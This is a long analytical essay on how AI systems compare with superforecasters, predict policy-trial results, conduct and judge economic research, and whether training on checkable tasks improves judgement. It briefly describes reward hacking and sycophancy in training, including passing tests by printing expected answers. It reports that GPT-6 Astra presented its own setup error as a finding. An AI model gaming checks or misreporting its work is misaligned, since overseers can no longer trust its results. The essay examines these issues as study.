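In October 2025, superforecasters were still more accurate than AI models, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Superforecasters' error was 68% lower than that of always guessing 50%, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. The best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. If that trend continued, they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

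*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that the gap was 0.017 by January 2026. Outside teams had begun to enter their own systems. The AI company xAI gave its model web search and a programming tool, had it make eight forecasts, and averaged them. Another company, Cassi, built a system that splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning.

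In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system came closest, with a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The figure was around 15% for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results don't prove that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate, but the institute thought they fitted parity better than an AI lead. However, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

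The institute now converts Brier scores to an index by subtracting the square root of the score from 1 and multiplying by 100. Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Harford reports overall figures of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI systems, both closer to guesswork than to perfect foresight. A forecaster could get 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't.

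### An old human baseline

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's data, reports that the superforecasters' score comes from one set of forecasts that 39 people made in July 2024. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so comparing their scores with the superforecasters' depends on the adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute admits becomes less reliable over time.

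Good Judgment argues in *Not So Fast* that AI has caught up only with superforecasters who worked mostly alone and did little updating. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticisms of the method are reasonable. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and a randomised trial found that teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment also thinks some market questions require little judgement. For example, someone with a good sports database can estimate whether Lionel Messi will score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo.

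The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. New forecasts would remove the two-year gap, but they would address the rest of Good Judgment's criticism only if the superforecasters could also work in teams and revise their answers.

Comparing index scores from different months can also be misleading. In April, superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. By August, the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6. Dominus points out the superforecasters' forecasts never changed. Their index fell because it depends on the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool, which had increased.

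### Copying the market

Another weakness of ForecastBench's main leaderboard is that the institute's own models get the market's recent forecast along with each market question. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with these forecasts and exactly matched them on 26 of 122 questions. Prediction markets are usually accurate, so a model can score well by copying them without being able to forecast anything itself.

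Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The market did significantly better than 442 of them, and none beat it by enough to rule out luck, given the number of comparisons. This test is demanding because the price that ForecastBench supplies is ten days older. But about three quarters of leaderboard entries did no better than copying that older price.

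Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast did best against the market, leading it by 0.022 and 0.017 Brier points. Either lead would be statistically significant if it were the only one tested. Other people had singled out these two before Dominus began, which is a good reason to test them separately. The superforecasters, like Cassi's system, had seen market prices, so both results measure what a forecaster can add to a market.

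Other tests also suggest that AI has trouble improving on markets. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did slightly worse than the market on 1,610 other questions. Good Judgment summarises a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast American interest rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based figures. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, the market-implied probability was a little over 90%, and the AI system's forecast was at one point below 90%. That one decision is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgement, since a forecast of 88% would have had a Brier score only 0.014 worse than theirs.

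Reliance on market prices is a problem for policy advice because few policy questions have a market. When the institute ran its own basic models on market questions without the price, their median index was 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price, it was 68.1. Unlike the best systems, the basic models couldn't look up the news, so 51.5 probably understates what AI can do without market prices. But ForecastBench's top scores still don't show how accurate AI would be about a policy with no market, such as a town's retraining scheme.

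### Bots against professionals

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the old baseline by giving AI systems and professional forecasters the same new questions in the same season. It hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. In spring 2026, ten professionals and the ten best bots answered 99 shared questions. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus combined each group's answers into a team forecast, usually by taking the median.

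*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the professionals in each comparison so far. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and negative scores mean the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
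| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the last two tournaments is too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals have kept more of an advantage. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

People took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, and an AI system came third. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, but an AI system won it. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Midway through the summer Cup, only two of the people and two of the AI systems from spring's top ten were in the top ten again.

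De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, attributes the bots' success mainly to the amount of research they can do. De Neufville works with the forecasting company Preseen, whose system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travel. A language model can do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week. Human forecasters often rely on judgement because they don't have time for the full analysis, so an AI system may not need equally good judgement to match them.

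### How soon AI might pull ahead

In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published its expert panel's forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. These dates already look late, since several systems had roughly matched that score by July. Todd found that superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress more generally.

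Some respondents who expected AI to win early doubted that the win would mean much. They thought AI had an advantage on weather, sport and finance, where data are plentiful, and that geopolitics would be harder for it. One respondent pointed out that with new AI entries every few weeks, one would eventually beat the benchmark by chance.

So far, AI forecasts about as well as trained people, which is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that it won't meaningfully outperform them on geopolitical events. But AI would also reach this level if it were on its way to surpassing them. Astral Codex Ten's best guess in July was that bots were very slightly better at forecasting finance and people very slightly better at everything else, including geopolitics.

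ForecastBench may also be a poor test of whether AI has a large lead. Dominus found that half of its market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. If the market correctly gives an event a 97% chance, even a perfect forecaster can hardly improve on that estimate. A better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would use political questions whose outcomes are still in doubt and let people work in teams, since the two were especially confident about teams.

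### From forecasts to policy advice

Most tournament questions have answers within a few months and come with exact rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Policy questions often involve longer periods and vaguer outcomes. A city considering a congestion charge, for example, cares about traffic in five or ten years and about whether the centre is a better place to live.

AI forecasts may also be less accurate further ahead. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) had 28 models forecast measles cases in American states for seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. The true number should exceed a well-calibrated forecast's 75th percentile no more than a quarter of the time, but it did so 82% of the time when the models forecast 20 weeks ahead. A health department that used these forecasts to prepare for a fairly bad season would usually have prepared for too few patients.

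Even an accurate long-range forecast may not help with a decision. De Neufville notes that decision makers get little from the probability of a single outcome, because they need to know what would make it more or less likely. A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if something else happens, may not show this either. A mayor could ask how fast traffic will be if the city adopts a charge and how fast if it doesn't, but the difference between the two answers may not be the effect of the charge.

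In a hypothetical group of 100 cities, traffic is getting worse in half and is stable in the rest. The first group is more likely to adopt a congestion charge, and the charge raises speeds by one mile an hour in every city that adopts it.

| | Worsening traffic | Stable traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that adopt a charge | 40 | 10 |
| Cities that don't | 10 | 40 |
| Later speed with a charge | 9 mph | 11 mph |
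| Later speed without one | 8 mph | 10 mph |

The average speed in cities that adopt a charge is (40 × 9 + 10 × 11) / 50, or 9.4 miles an hour. In the others it is (10 × 8 + 40 × 10) / 50, or 9.6. An AI system that knew only whether a city had adopted a charge should forecast these averages, and it would earn an excellent score. But a mayor who relied on the difference between the forecasts for advice would wrongly conclude that charges slow traffic slightly, when they speed it up in every city.

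In this example, the problem goes away if the AI system also has data on how traffic is changing in each city. Among cities with worsening traffic, it would forecast 9 miles an hour with a charge and 8 without, and the difference is the true effect. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, suggests using AI to do this with many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a team of people to forecast but manageable for AI.

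This method works only if the variables cover every important reason why cities that adopt charges differ from those that don't. Adding the wrong variable can also hide the effect. A charge speeds up traffic partly by keeping cars out of the centre, so comparing cities with equal numbers of cars there would leave out much of the benefit the mayor wants to measure.

AI systems may also be worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found a significant gap about a year ago. The experts Alexander spoke to believe AI still trails top superforecasters on conditional questions, and the institute is preparing a better test.

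Causal forecasts about a real city are even harder to check, but in a simulation researchers can see what happens with and without a change. Lee and colleagues paused eight games of Freeciv, in which computer-controlled civilisations compete, and replayed each one 1,000 times from that point to estimate how likely each outcome was. They asked AI models for forecasts, told them one thing that happened later in the game, and asked again. When the new fact made a real difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. Across all questions, their second forecasts were on average no more accurate than their first.

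Lee and colleagues also tested causal forecasts directly, using a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. They ran the epidemic with and without a vaccination campaign on day 21 and asked models how many people would catch the disease over the following weeks. More capable models were generally more accurate. All 23 models that answered every question were more accurate than a forecast that left out the vaccine, so their forecasts reflected some of its effect.

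When no vaccine was available, however, only 7 of 24 AI models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used no information the models lacked. Lee and colleagues ran most models with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, which probably lowered their scores. A health ministry could have an AI agent run the equations instead of asking it to estimate the number of infections directly.

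## How well AI judges the effects of policies

The best AI models can predict the results of many policy experiments before anyone publishes them, with margins of error about as wide as they should be. It is less clear how well AI can conduct policy research, partly because other AI systems have done most of the grading in tests of this ability.

Some tests check whether AI can understand policies and write sensible recommendations, but a model can do both without being able to predict a policy's effects. *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on about 21,000 questions about American and Chinese policies, and the best model got about two thirds of them right. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) gave three models evidence from reports on care homes, foster care and child protection, and found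 that they could write recommendations that reflected the main lessons. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably do better.

### Published results

When researchers tested fines for parents who collected their children late from nursery, lateness unexpectedly became more common, because parents began to treat the fine as a price. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tested four AI models on this experiment and 39 other published policy evaluations. In the easier format, the models answered yes or no to a claim about a policy's effect. In the harder one, they chose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. Each model answered each question ten times in each of five wordings, for 8,000 answers in all.

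The models were right 79.6% of the time overall, 98.7% on the easier format and 69.3% on the harder one. GPT-5.2 did best, at 96.3% overall, and GPT-4.1 did worst, at 67.6%. The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model.

| How the question was worded | Accuracy on the harder format |
|---|---|
| With a template for listing causes and possible confusions | 94.0% |
| With an instruction to think step by step | 93.1% |
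| Plainly | 72.0% |
| With an instruction to answer as an experienced econometrician | 53.3% |
| With a false "analyst consensus" that the policy had no effect | 34.2% |

Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, so the false consensus made the models almost useless. A model should give some weight to a real consensus among analysts, because it is relevant evidence. But officials often have a view before they ask for advice, and a model that drops a correct answer when they mention that view is little help to them.

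Asking the models the same question repeatedly did not help much either. If a model has a 70% chance of being right and its mistakes are independent, the majority of nine answers will be right 90% of the time. But when Yanjie He took the most common of ten answers, overall accuracy rose only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models tended to make the same mistake each time. They were right about the nursery fines in only 39% of attempts.

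Newer models have probably surpassed most of these results, since GPT-5.2 already had a nearly perfect score. It also did much better than the others when the question included the false consensus. It averaged 94.3% across the five wordings on the harder format, so it must have been right at least 71% of the time with the false consensus, even if it made no mistakes with the other four wordings.

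### Recall and prediction

The 40 evaluations were well known, and Yanjie He chose them partly because the models had probably seen them in training. A model could therefore know a result without being able to work it out. Suppose a model remembers 70% of the results and guesses at random among three answers for the rest. Its expected score is

0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8,

or 80%. If a government asked the same model about a policy nobody had tried, it would be right only a third of the time.

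The models did no better on the most-cited studies, which suggests they weren't just repeating memorized results. But all 40 studies were prominent, so citation counts may be a poor guide to which ones a model had memorized.

A stronger test uses experiments whose results were not public when the model was trained. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate people's answers to each version of a survey, and used the difference between versions as its prediction of the effect. The predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. They were also accurate for studies the model could not have seen, and a project page, *Predicting results of social science experiments using large language models*, reports a correlation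 of 0.90 with the real effects for unpublished studies.

However, GPT-4 consistently overestimated how large the effects were, which a correlation doesn't show. If three programmes raise employment by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. A minister could use these predictions to choose the best programme, but not to decide whether it was worth the money. Surveys also mostly measure what people say rather than what they do, which is what governments usually want to change.

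### Trials that had not reported

The most relevant test so far is Eva Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). Economists often publish a detailed plan before they begin a trial. Vivalt gave AI models the plans for trials whose first results appeared in 2026, after the models' training data ended, and asked for the expected size of each effect and a range for it. The models had no web access. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all about randomised trials.

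To compare effects on outcomes as different as income and test scores, Vivalt expressed them in standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome varies between people. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the test, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about $1,060 in annual earnings if their standard deviation is $20,000.

Vivalt also compared the models with two simple rules, using the average squared error, where lower is better.

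| Forecast | Average squared error on papers since May 2026 |
|---|---|
| No effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 47% lower than that of always predicting no effect. Some of the remaining error comes from the trials, which measure true effects imprecisely because they include a limited number of people. After Vivalt corrected for this where possible, the model's error was 62% lower than that of predicting no effect.

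Most of the models also estimated their uncertainty well. For five of the six, between 75% and 83% of the results fell inside ranges meant to contain 80% of them. Only GPT-5.1's ranges were clearly too narrow. Errors were generally larger where the ranges were wider, so a ministry could use the width of the ranges to decide which policies most need a trial.

Leaked results are unlikely to explain the models' success, although some might have entered the training data despite the dates. The models recognised results from papers that Vivalt had already excluded because their findings had appeared earlier, but reported recognising none from the papers that remained. Vivalt also removed the best-predicted papers one at a time, up to half the sample, and every model's predictions were still more accurate than using the average effect in the remaining papers as the prediction.

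GPT-5.1 was clearly worse than the others, but the newer models differed little from one another. They may be close to the limit of what anyone can predict from a plan, or the sample may be too small to show further progress.

The models had an easier task than most government advisers. A trial plan specifies the programme, the participants, the outcome and when researchers will measure it, while a minister with only a rough idea for a retraining scheme would give a model much less information. Vivalt found that results were generally easier to predict when the plan was longer. Vivalt also had to drop most of the 14,103 questions first drawn from the plans, usually because the papers reported no single number that clearly answered them.

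National policies can also have effects that a small trial would miss. If 500 laid-off clerks take a retraining course, they may find work by getting ahead of other applicants, but if 500,000 take it, many will compete with one another. A model could accurately predict the result of the trial and still be wrong about the national programme.

Vivalt did not ask human forecasters the same questions, but other studies suggest that human forecasters would not be hard to beat. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about research projects. People overestimated effects on average, as GPT-4 did, though their average forecast was still a good guide. In *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, Otis asked 863 academic experts to predict the results of seven large trials and found that only 65% of individual experts could identify the better of two policies.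 A ministry without a trial to rely on would do well to consult the models if the alternative is human forecasts like these.

### Predicting people without predicting effects

AI does much worse in a study of two trials that encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) used models to simulate each participant and compared the results with official vaccination records from Ghana and Sweden. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants used to test the models. Four open models, after training on related trials and surveys, estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

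GPT-4o's estimate was 4.2 points, which matches the published result. But its training came after publication, so it may have remembered the answer.

The team then trained the open models on data from a fifth of the participants in each trial. The models became much better at predicting how many people in each group would get vaccinated. In Sweden, where participants had answered questions about their attitudes to vaccines, they also became better at predicting which people would. But they still underestimated the effect of the payment. The measured effect happened to be only 1.6 points among the Swedish participants used for training, and the models trained only on those participants predicted an effect of between 1.6 and 2.8 points.

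A model can predict well who will get vaccinated and still be wrong about the effect of paying people to do it, because most of the differences between people have nothing to do with the payment. Someone who distrusts vaccines is unlikely to get one whether or not they are offered 200 kronor. According to Batistoni and colleagues, an effect of 5 percentage points changes the Brier score, a measure of prediction error, by only about 0.002, so a model can miss the effect completely and lose little accuracy.

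Even a large trial may be too imprecise to show whether a model predicts effects accurately. Across the five Swedish treatments, the models trained only on the trial's participants had typical errors of 2.3 to 3.0 points. Predicting no effect gave an error of 2.3, and chance variation in the trial's results could produce an error of up to 3.5. Tests of AI advisers therefore need many trials, as in Vivalt's study.

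These results are weak evidence about today's best models, because four of the five models were small and GPT-4o is old. Vivalt also asked for the effect directly, instead of simulating each participant, which may be a better way to use AI.

### AI as a policy researcher

Governments also need new research when nobody has studied a policy or planned a trial. In the University of Zurich's Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, AI agents do this research without human help. They choose a policy question, download and analyse public data, and write a paper. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, then judges papers by comparing them in pairs, including some written by people and published in two leading economics journals.

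*Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the human papers had an average Elo rating of 1743, against 1263 for the AI papers. Under Elo, a rating system from chess, a paper gains points by winning comparisons, and gains more by beating a highly rated opponent. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reports that human papers won 82.9% of their comparisons.

The competition put the AI agents at a disadvantage, because the human papers had passed review at journals that reject most submissions and the AI papers had not been through any similar selection. Much of the analysis that governments use would probably lose to those human papers too.

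Li tried to find out why the AI papers lost. Two models trained on past publication decisions graded a short summary of each paper's idea, and the Google model graded how well the paper carried the idea out. The human papers led by 2.23 standard deviations on ideas and 0.90 on execution. Li attributes about 71% of the overall gap to ideas, which is the share that 2.23 makes up of the two leads combined:

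2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90) ≈ 0.71.

This treats a standard deviation of either kind as equally important, and it measures ideas by their chance of publication in a prestigious journal. A finance ministry needs an answer to its own question, even if the question isn't original enough for a journal. Weak ideas therefore matter less for an adviser than for an academic.

The agents' weakness at explaining why a policy worked is more serious, and it was the largest gap in execution. A retraining course might raise earnings because it teaches useful skills, or because employers prefer applicants with the certificate. In the second case, giving everyone the certificate would achieve very little. An adviser who knows only that the course raised earnings can't tell a government whether to expand it.

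About 74% of the AI papers used difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human papers. This method compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. The AI papers probably used it more because the project has agents search for sudden policy changes that suit it. But the method may not work for studying transformative AI, because it needs places that a change hasn't reached, and transformative AI may reach everywhere.

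Zampa also found that AI papers had higher ratings when their subjects were well studied, which may mean that AI does worse on new problems. Human papers showed no such pattern. Zampa used about 1.7 million economics abstracts to measure how much earlier work existed on subjects close to each paper's own. If the AI judge simply preferred familiar subjects, it should have favoured human papers on those subjects too. Zampa considers the evidence only suggestive because there were just 41 human papers.

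If AI research is weaker on unfamiliar subjects, it will be least useful on questions that the spread of AI creates, such as how to tax computing power. Newer agents probably do better work than the papers from April 2026 show. It is harder to know whether they have also improved on unfamiliar subjects, because few people have written about those and there is little good work to compare theirs with.

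### AI judges

AI judges preferred AI submissions in an experiment by the economist Serafin Grundl, whereas the judge in Zurich preferred human papers. Grundl gave 146 human teams and three AI systems the same data and asked how DACA had affected full-time work. DACA is an American programme that lets some immigrants who arrived as children work legally. RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026) describes how Grundl gave the researchers less freedom with each task. They could design their own study in the first, had to use a given design in the second, and also received a dataset ready to analyse in the third.

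AI systems and human economists produced estimates with similar medians, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*. Separate runs of the same AI system gave different answers, much as human teams do with identical data, but the human teams produced more extreme estimates. Three AI reviewers compared the same 300 groups of four submissions, and each group had one submission from a human team and three from AI. On average, every reviewer ranked GPT-5.4's submissions first and the human teams' last.

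Nobody knows the true effect of DACA on full-time work, so nobody can say whose estimates were closest. The reviewers read the code and the reports, and may have rewarded clear writing and long lists of checks more than correct analysis. Two of the three reviewers were the same models as two of the competitors. The third, Google's Gemini, had no submission of its own and still produced the same ranking, so favouritism towards a model's own work can't be the whole explanation. But AI models may all favour the kind of report that AI writes. Reviewing more submissions would average out the reviewers' random mistakes, but it wouldn't remove a preference they all share.

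Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, found direct evidence that AI judges and researchers favor different feedback. They asked the researchers who wrote 44 economics papers to rank three AI reports on their own paper by how useful each would be for improving it. Researchers who remembered the report from their journal's human referee usually ranked it above all three AI reports and never ranked it last, whereas three AI judges almost always ranked it last.

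The authors' opinions could also be wrong, and they may have favored a report that led to publication. But they knew their papers well and had to act on the referee's advice. The AI judges were also unreliable at identifying the best AI report. The authors preferred the one a model wrote in a single pass, while Gemini would have chosen one from a more elaborate system that processed about thirty times as much text.

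Grundl's result shows that AI agents can produce analyses that other AI systems judge to be at least as good as those of human teams. A stronger test would be to plant a known effect in artificial data and score the agents on how close their estimates are to it.

Tests with known answers already exist for smaller parts of policy evaluation. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared chatbots with agents at writing code for statistical analysis. Agents avoided almost all failures in which the program stopped or left out a result, but only about half of those in which it ran normally and gave a wrong number. Anyone who read only the finished results would therefore miss most of the remaining errors.

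### Agreement with leading economists

Another way to judge AI advice without knowing the right answer is to compare it with experts' views. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly asks panels of leading economists how far they agree with statements about economic policy. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) tested 15 models on 885 of these statements. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose the experts' most common answer 64.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 63.6%, and Grok 4.1, which came last, 45.2%.

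A match rate of 64% is better than it sounds, because there were five possible answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the experts often disagreed. If half of them agree with a statement, 30% are uncertain and 20% disagree, an expert picked at random has only a 50% chance of giving the most common answer. Many of the models' misses were also small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within one step of the most common answer 96.6% of the time.

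The models did worst on questions that divided the experts. Their match rates were lower for statements from after 2019, but most of the drop disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for how much the experts disagreed and how unsure they were. A government probably needs an adviser most on these questions, since it can look up the answer when economists agree.

The models were also too confident. Their average confidence was 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 5.8 for the experts. They almost never chose "strongly agree", so an official who read only their answers would not have noticed the overconfidence. Thirteen of the 15 models gave reasons closer to the views of economists who favour free markets than to those of economists who favour intervention.

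Some of these results may not hold for newer models. Gürdal and Torul left extended reasoning off for most of the models, and in Vivalt's test the newer models were much better calibrated than GPT-5.1. Match rates may not rise as much, since GPT-4o, a far older model, already matched the experts 61.4% of the time, almost as often as GPT-5.2. The match rate also can't show that a model is better than the experts, because a model would score lower for being right when most of them were wrong.

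## Whether training on checkable tasks improves judgement

AI models can already predict the results of many policy trials, but nobody has shown which part of their training gave them this skill. If it is a by-product of learning mathematics and programming, AI advice should keep improving as companies compete to build models that program better. If it comes from separate training on tasks that are harder to check, advice could fall behind whenever companies neglect that training. People who expect transformation first and people who expect good advice in time disagree mainly about which of these is true.

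### How a score changes a model

Suppose a model writes eight programs for calculating tax bills, and two of them pass a set of automatic tests. A passing program scores 1 and a failing one 0, so the average score is 0.25. The training software then adjusts the model in proportion to

score − average score.

The difference is +0.75 for the passing programs, so every step the model took in writing them becomes a little more likely, and −0.25 for the failing ones, whose steps become a little less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so models learn most from tasks they sometimes get right.

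A program that works gets +0.75, and so does one that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, because the calculation doesn't take into account why a program passed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of looking for signs of disease. Programmers can often fix such a problem by writing better tests. A memo on retraining laid-off clerks has no tests to improve, so developers have to score it some other way.

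### When no test exists

One substitute is human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Its scores usually follow the rule

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

One memo might estimate the effect of a retraining course at between −2 and +6 percentage points and recommend a trial, while another confidently predicts +5. If 70% of raters prefer the confident memo, the rule scores it 0.85 higher, even if the evidence supports only the cautious one. Training on such scores is one cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

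Ratings can still make answers more accurate if raters catch some of the mistakes. Suppose an answer's score is its correctness plus its appeal, and that the two vary independently and follow normal distributions. When training favours higher scores, the expected share of the gain that goes to correctness is

variance of correctness / (variance of correctness + variance of appeal).

Three quarters of the gain goes to correctness if correctness varies three times as much as appeal, but only a quarter does if appeal varies three times as much as correctness. Policy memos are probably closer to the second case, because raters can't see which recommendation would have worked. If the most appealing answers also tend to be the least correct, as with the overconfident memo, training can make a model's advice worse.

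Developers can instead list what a good answer should contain and have another model check each item. A memo might get two points for giving a margin of error, two for citing a trial and one for setting out the costs. It can't get these points through charm alone, but it could get full marks even if the margin is far too narrow and the trial studied a very different group of workers.

Models can also work out what a judge rewards without seeing its criteria. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write instructions for producing text, see how a judge with hidden criteria scored the results, and try again, with a limit on the number of scores. Leading models did better as they received more scores. Reinforcement learning usually provides far more, so a model could learn which flaws a judge misses as well as which standards it applies.

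A third option is to score the model on a related question that has a checkable answer. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Carl Shulman gives the example of a newspaper article that misleads readers even though every statement in it is true. People may disagree about whether the article is misleading, but researchers can ask readers factual questions before and after they read it, such as how much wheat Iowa produces, and compare their answers with official statistics. They could then score an AI system's articles by how much readers' answers improve. However, the score covers only the questions researchers thought to ask, so a model might inform readers about wheat while misleading them about other subjects.

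### Signs that judgement is improving

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues looked for progress on work that no program can score, and found that models are improving at both this work and code. One such task is designing new tests of AI ability. According to Newsroom America, METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably low, because METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful.

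Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That is discouraging for anyone who wants AI judges to apply written criteria, since a judge that scores arguments badly will train other models to make the same mistakes.

Paid freelance work gives a larger sample. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's and count it as a success if it is at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, though some of the gain may come from better software around the model.

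Training with written criteria has worked outside mathematics and code too. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the models scored over a quarter higher than models trained on a single overall mark from an AI judge. But HealthBench scores are also given by an AI judge, which applies criteria written by doctors. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to meet doctors' criteria, but it doesn't show that patients who followed the model's advice would be healthier.

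Eva Vivalt's test avoids this problem because it compared predictions with the results of real trials. GPT-6 Astra's predictions had about half the error of always predicting no effect, and its developer probably didn't train it specifically to predict the results of development and labour trials. This is probably the best evidence so far that some general skill carries over to policy questions.

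None of these gains shows that the skill came from training on checkable tasks. Companies also train their models on human ratings and written criteria, and larger models learn more from ordinary text, including thousands of published economics papers. A model's judgement could improve for these reasons even if training on code contributed nothing.

### Signs that judgement lags behind

If skill carried over freely between fields, faster progress in programming should bring faster progress elsewhere. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, but all three focus on programming and mathematics. It found no similar change on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models can't use external tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working without tools, so the training may not have carried over even to this fairly similar task. But Epoch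 had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a speed-up.

Fields can also differ for reasons that have little to do with judgement. METR (2026) noted in January that time horizons were about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, partly because models were bad at interpreting images. An adviser who works from documents would not need that skill.

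Epoch's test on its own staff's work comes closer to what an adviser does, because it includes planning research and deciding what the results mean. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to employees. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

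In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The same mistake would be serious in a government adviser, who might lose touch with a fifth of the people on a retraining course and report that they had failed to find work.

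No model met the full standard on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Hong reports that on research tasks the six models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. If developers used such models as judges, training would push other models away from the better human answers.

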